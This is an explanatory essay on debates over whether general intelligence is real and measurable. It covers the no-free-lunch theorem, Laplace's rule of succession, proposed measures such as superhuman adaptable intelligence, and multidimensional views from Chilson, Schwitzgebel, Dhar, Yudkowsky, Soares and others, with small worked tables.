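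These examples show that people are not the best at everything, but hardly anyone claims that they are. A decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still an all-rounder. Hassabis made a similar point when he said it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, as well as science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis's main argument by saying that even if a brain could learn anything in principle, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Rules that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts show how small this share is. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so writing down a typical rule would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers could store. But a typical rule of this kind is a list of random answers, which nobody needs to learn.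 The rules that people do need, such as how to diagnose a disease from its symptoms, are much shorter because they have patterns. The objection weakens Hassabis's argument only if every possible problem counts equally.

Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. Given unlimited time and memory, a laptop would eventually reproduce any computable data by blindly trying programs until one worked, but nobody would call it as intelligent as a person. The important difference is how much a system can learn with limited time and data, which both sides could agree to measure.

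### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average performance on cases they have not seen.

A small example shows why. A process produces three results, each heads (H) or tails (T), and a learner sees the first two and predicts the third. The "repeat" method predicts the same result as the second, and the "switch" method predicts the opposite. Repeat is right for four of the eight possible sequences (HHH, TTT, HTT and THH), and switch is right for the other four.

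| Probability of each sequence | Repeat is right | Switch is right |
|---|---|---|
| All eight equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| HHH and TTT 35% each, the rest 5% each | 80% | 20% |
| HTH and THT 35% each, the rest 5% each | 20% | 80% |

No cleverer method could beat 50% in the first row, because heads and tails are equally likely to follow whatever the learner has seen.

The standard reply is that real problems are not like the first row. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied this way to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had used the theorem to deny that general intelligence exists. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that someone who considered all sequences equally likely would still expect tails half the time after seeing a thousand heads in a row.

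Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods perform equally well on average at search problems, in which the goal is to find the best option. The problems must be equally likely, and the set must include every version of each problem made by shuffling the outcomes among the options. Similar delivery routes, however, usually have similar lengths, and shuffling those lengths at random would produce a problem that doesn't occur in any real town. Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical sets of problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

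Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems do not imply that all problems are equally likely. He uses that assumption as a mathematical tool, though *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) notes that he had earlier given it a preferred status. He warns that showing the real world is uneven, with some problems more likely than others, does not show which method works better in it. The second and third rows of the table are equally uneven but favour opposite methods. Defenders of broad learning therefore need evidence that their methods suit the problems people face.

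In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show that real datasets have short descriptions, unlike nearly all random ones, and that neural networks favour simple patterns. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. One learner can apparently serve many fields because the fields share some structure.

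Goldfeder and colleagues' second version of the argument does not assume equal probabilities. It holds that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is true if every task needs separate learning, but a child who learns to read doesn't have to learn each book separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several related tasks can help, but add that it can do harm when the tasks compete for a network's capacity. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist.

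That prediction is testable, but they allow an exception for a broad system that specialises internally, for example by sending different questions to different parts of its network. If every successful generalist can count as a collection of specialists, no result could refute the prediction.

The theorem also leaves room for ranking some learners by generality. Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from experience. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads of

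$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a one-in-six chance. A third learner can also spot repeating patterns. The table shows how often each would be right in the long run if it always guessed the more likely side.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Repeating HTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 73% | 73% | 7% | 33% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% |
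| Pattern spotter | 73% | 93% | 100% |

After the first few flips, when the fixed rule has an advantage on the coin that suits it, each predictor Pareto-dominates the one above it. This ranking also depends on the list of sources, since no learner dominates another across all computable environments.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI that is achievable, consistent and measurable, and they criticize every definition of general intelligence they survey. They reject the comparison with a well-educated adult, on which GPT-5 scored just under 60%, because an educated adult is not truly general. This is an objection to the name, since the score would be just as informative if it were called "similarity to an educated adult". They reply that names matter when they define a field's aim, because researchers who try to match people may neglect useful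 things that people cannot do. That is a good reason to choose another goal, but it does not make the measurement wrong.

Some critics call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in the vast range of environments it covers. But a measure can be useful even if no system can reach the top of its scale.

Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This measure has an advantage over adding up existing skills, because a system can score high on familiar tasks by memorising them. LeCun has since made a similar point about language models, arguing that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity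 "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

"Speed" still needs a definition. A system could learn a task in a few hours but need millions of examples, or need few examples but use a lot of electricity. Its earlier training also matters, as practice did when the chimpanzee Ayumu competed with students. As stated, Goldfeder and colleagues' measure does not account for prior knowledge and experience, unlike Chollet's definition of intelligence, which they consider closest to their own.

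Requiring tasks to be important or useful also reintroduces the weighting problem. Suppose system A needs 2 hours to learn to read X-rays and 50 to learn to weld, while system B needs 20 and 10. With equal weights, B is faster, averaging 15 hours to A's 26. If reading X-rays counts for 80% of the total, A is faster, with a weighted average of 11.6 hours to B's 18. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined utility, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument. It may not affect the case for building adaptable systems, but it determines which of these two systems ranks first.

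They also object to OpenAI's definition, which covers most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. The same difficulty applies to SAI, since nobody can time a system learning every human task and testers have to choose a sample.

### Many dimensions

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the idea of general intelligence but reject ranking it on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. An animal or machine can have more or less of this ability, they argue, but it varies along an enormous number of dimensions.

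Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone trying to reduce intelligence to one number. This person would have to divide mental work into types of task, weight each type, score a system on all of them and combine the scores, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses. The resulting "Model X" might give a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

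The way tasks are divided into categories can alone cause this, even if every category has equal weight. The scores in the next table are all invented. Model X has four categories: writing, mathematics, programming and physical tasks. Model Y has three: desk work, handling objects and navigation.

| | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 |
| Programming | 60 | 90 |
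| Handling objects | 90 | 20 |
| Finding the way | 90 | 40 |
| **Model X average** | 67.5 | 75 |
| **Model Y average** | 80 | 50 |

The AI system wins under Model X because desk work fills three of the four categories. Model Y's categories are not obviously better or worse, but desk work fills only one of the three.

The argument is convincing for systems with opposite strengths, but it does not show that every comparison is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. One factor explains most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores, so a single number loses much less information when comparing these models with each other than when comparing a model with a person.

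A single silly mistake or excellent score therefore does not settle whether a system has broad ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, and nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack intelligence. The short program from 2003 did very well on IQ tests without having broad ability.

Both consequences concern a single result. Failures on many unrelated tasks would be good evidence against broad ability, and so would failure at something that many other tasks require, such as remembering instructions. A single kind of mistake can also be reason enough not to use a system for a particular job. For example, a self-driving car that sometimes fails to detect pedestrians is unfit for the road even if it does everything else well.

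### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They find that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, which is often treated as an intelligence test, do not necessarily rank higher when people vote on chatbots' answers. They define generality as a model's average score, with each task weighted by $Q$, the probability of meeting it, as in Hernández-Orallo's formula. Under their assumptions, testing 25 independent tasks instead of one would cut the error in estimating this average by about a factor of five, but the estimate would apply only to the $Q$ the tester has chosen.

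In some cases $Q$ can be measured. A company can count how often its staff ask for translations, summaries and code, and rank models for that mix. No such record exists for intelligence in general, so Dhar and colleagues have replaced the problem of ranking intelligence with the problem of choosing $Q$. They also recognize that two systems with equal averages can fail on very different tasks, and adopt Hernández-Orallo's method of checking how success changes with difficulty. That method still needs a scale of difficulty that suits every system.

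One argument against a single scale uses a story about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer trains a robot in all three sports and succeeds. The second trains one in only two, and it fails at polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence" and also fails, because no single set of traits can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports. But the third engineer's failure is an assumption of the story. Human athletes do carry fitness and coordination from one sport to another, so experiments are needed to determine whether a common ability exists.

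### Routes and maps

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares believe that the term "general intelligence" refers to something real. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, and Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to new places, avoid traffic and even help plan another town's streets.

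The example shows why breadth need not mean dividing effort among many separate tasks. In a town with 20 destinations, Alice would have to memorise 190 routes to drive between any two of them, even if each return journey reversed the way there, while Beth needs only one map. Specialisation is still useful for someone who only drives to the airport and back, and Beth's map is useless in another town, though her skill at reading maps still applies there. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat generality as a matter of degree.

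The difference is also easy to test. Alice and Beth may look equally capable on familiar journeys, but closing a road or naming a new destination would show how they differ. Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. Goldfeder and colleagues propose something close to this, although the two groups disagree about whether to call the result general.

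Yudkowsky and Soares also compare game-playing programs. Deep Blue could play only chess, while a variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo set new records in chess and did well at Atari video games. The newer method is clearly more general, but engineers used it to train a separate, specialized player for each game, which is partly what LeCun's group recommends.

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* acknowledges having no formal theory of generality and no way to count environments or challenges. It says that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity, but still describes a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. These two positions are consistent, because a ranking can be obvious for some pairs and undefined for others.

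Their evidence for human versatility is less clear. People fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale, but in machines that thousands of others designed and built. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, including its tools, language and companions. They compare it to an electric circuit, in which a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but not alone. They conclude that intelligence cannot be compared between agents on one scale.

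Barack and Jaegle are right that a result should include the operating conditions. A person with a library and a calculator should not be compared with a model that has neither, unless the purpose is to measure how much those tools help. But the conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Abu Dhabi's drone races compared people and software in a shared setting, and the results were informative about that setting.

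### Words and facts

Much of the dispute is about words. Dhar and colleagues want to keep "generality" and drop "intelligence", while Goldfeder and colleagues want to keep "intelligence" and drop "general". LeCun denies that general intelligence exists but expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". A commenter quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* says that most people would call such a machine an artificial general intelligence (AGI). All the participants accept that people learn an impressive range of skills and that no finite mind can learn everything.

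Several disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. The participants have not agreed on a test, but their claims imply what should count as evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists beat generalists built with the same resources (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Specialists win on most tasks | One broad system matches them |
| Different abilities are weakly related across kinds of mind (Chilson and Schwitzgebel) | Success on one kind of task says little about others when people and machines take the same tests | One number predicts most of the scores |
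| Intelligence tests are a poor guide to usefulness (Dhar and colleagues) | Their scores fail to predict results on practical tasks | They predict these better than other tests do |
| Some learning carries over to very different problems (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Training in one field speeds up learning in distant ones | Every new field requires starting again |

The first test would need a rule, fixed in advance, for when a system with specialised parts still counts as one system. The second would need tests that suit both people and machines.

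LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about timing. Fortune (2026) reports that both told audiences at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it. But LeCun had dismissed predictions of AGI within a year or two as delusional, while Hassabis told Google's 2026 developer conference that it was possible within five years. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. If nothing close to that exists by 2031, his forecast will look too optimistic, whatever such a system is called.
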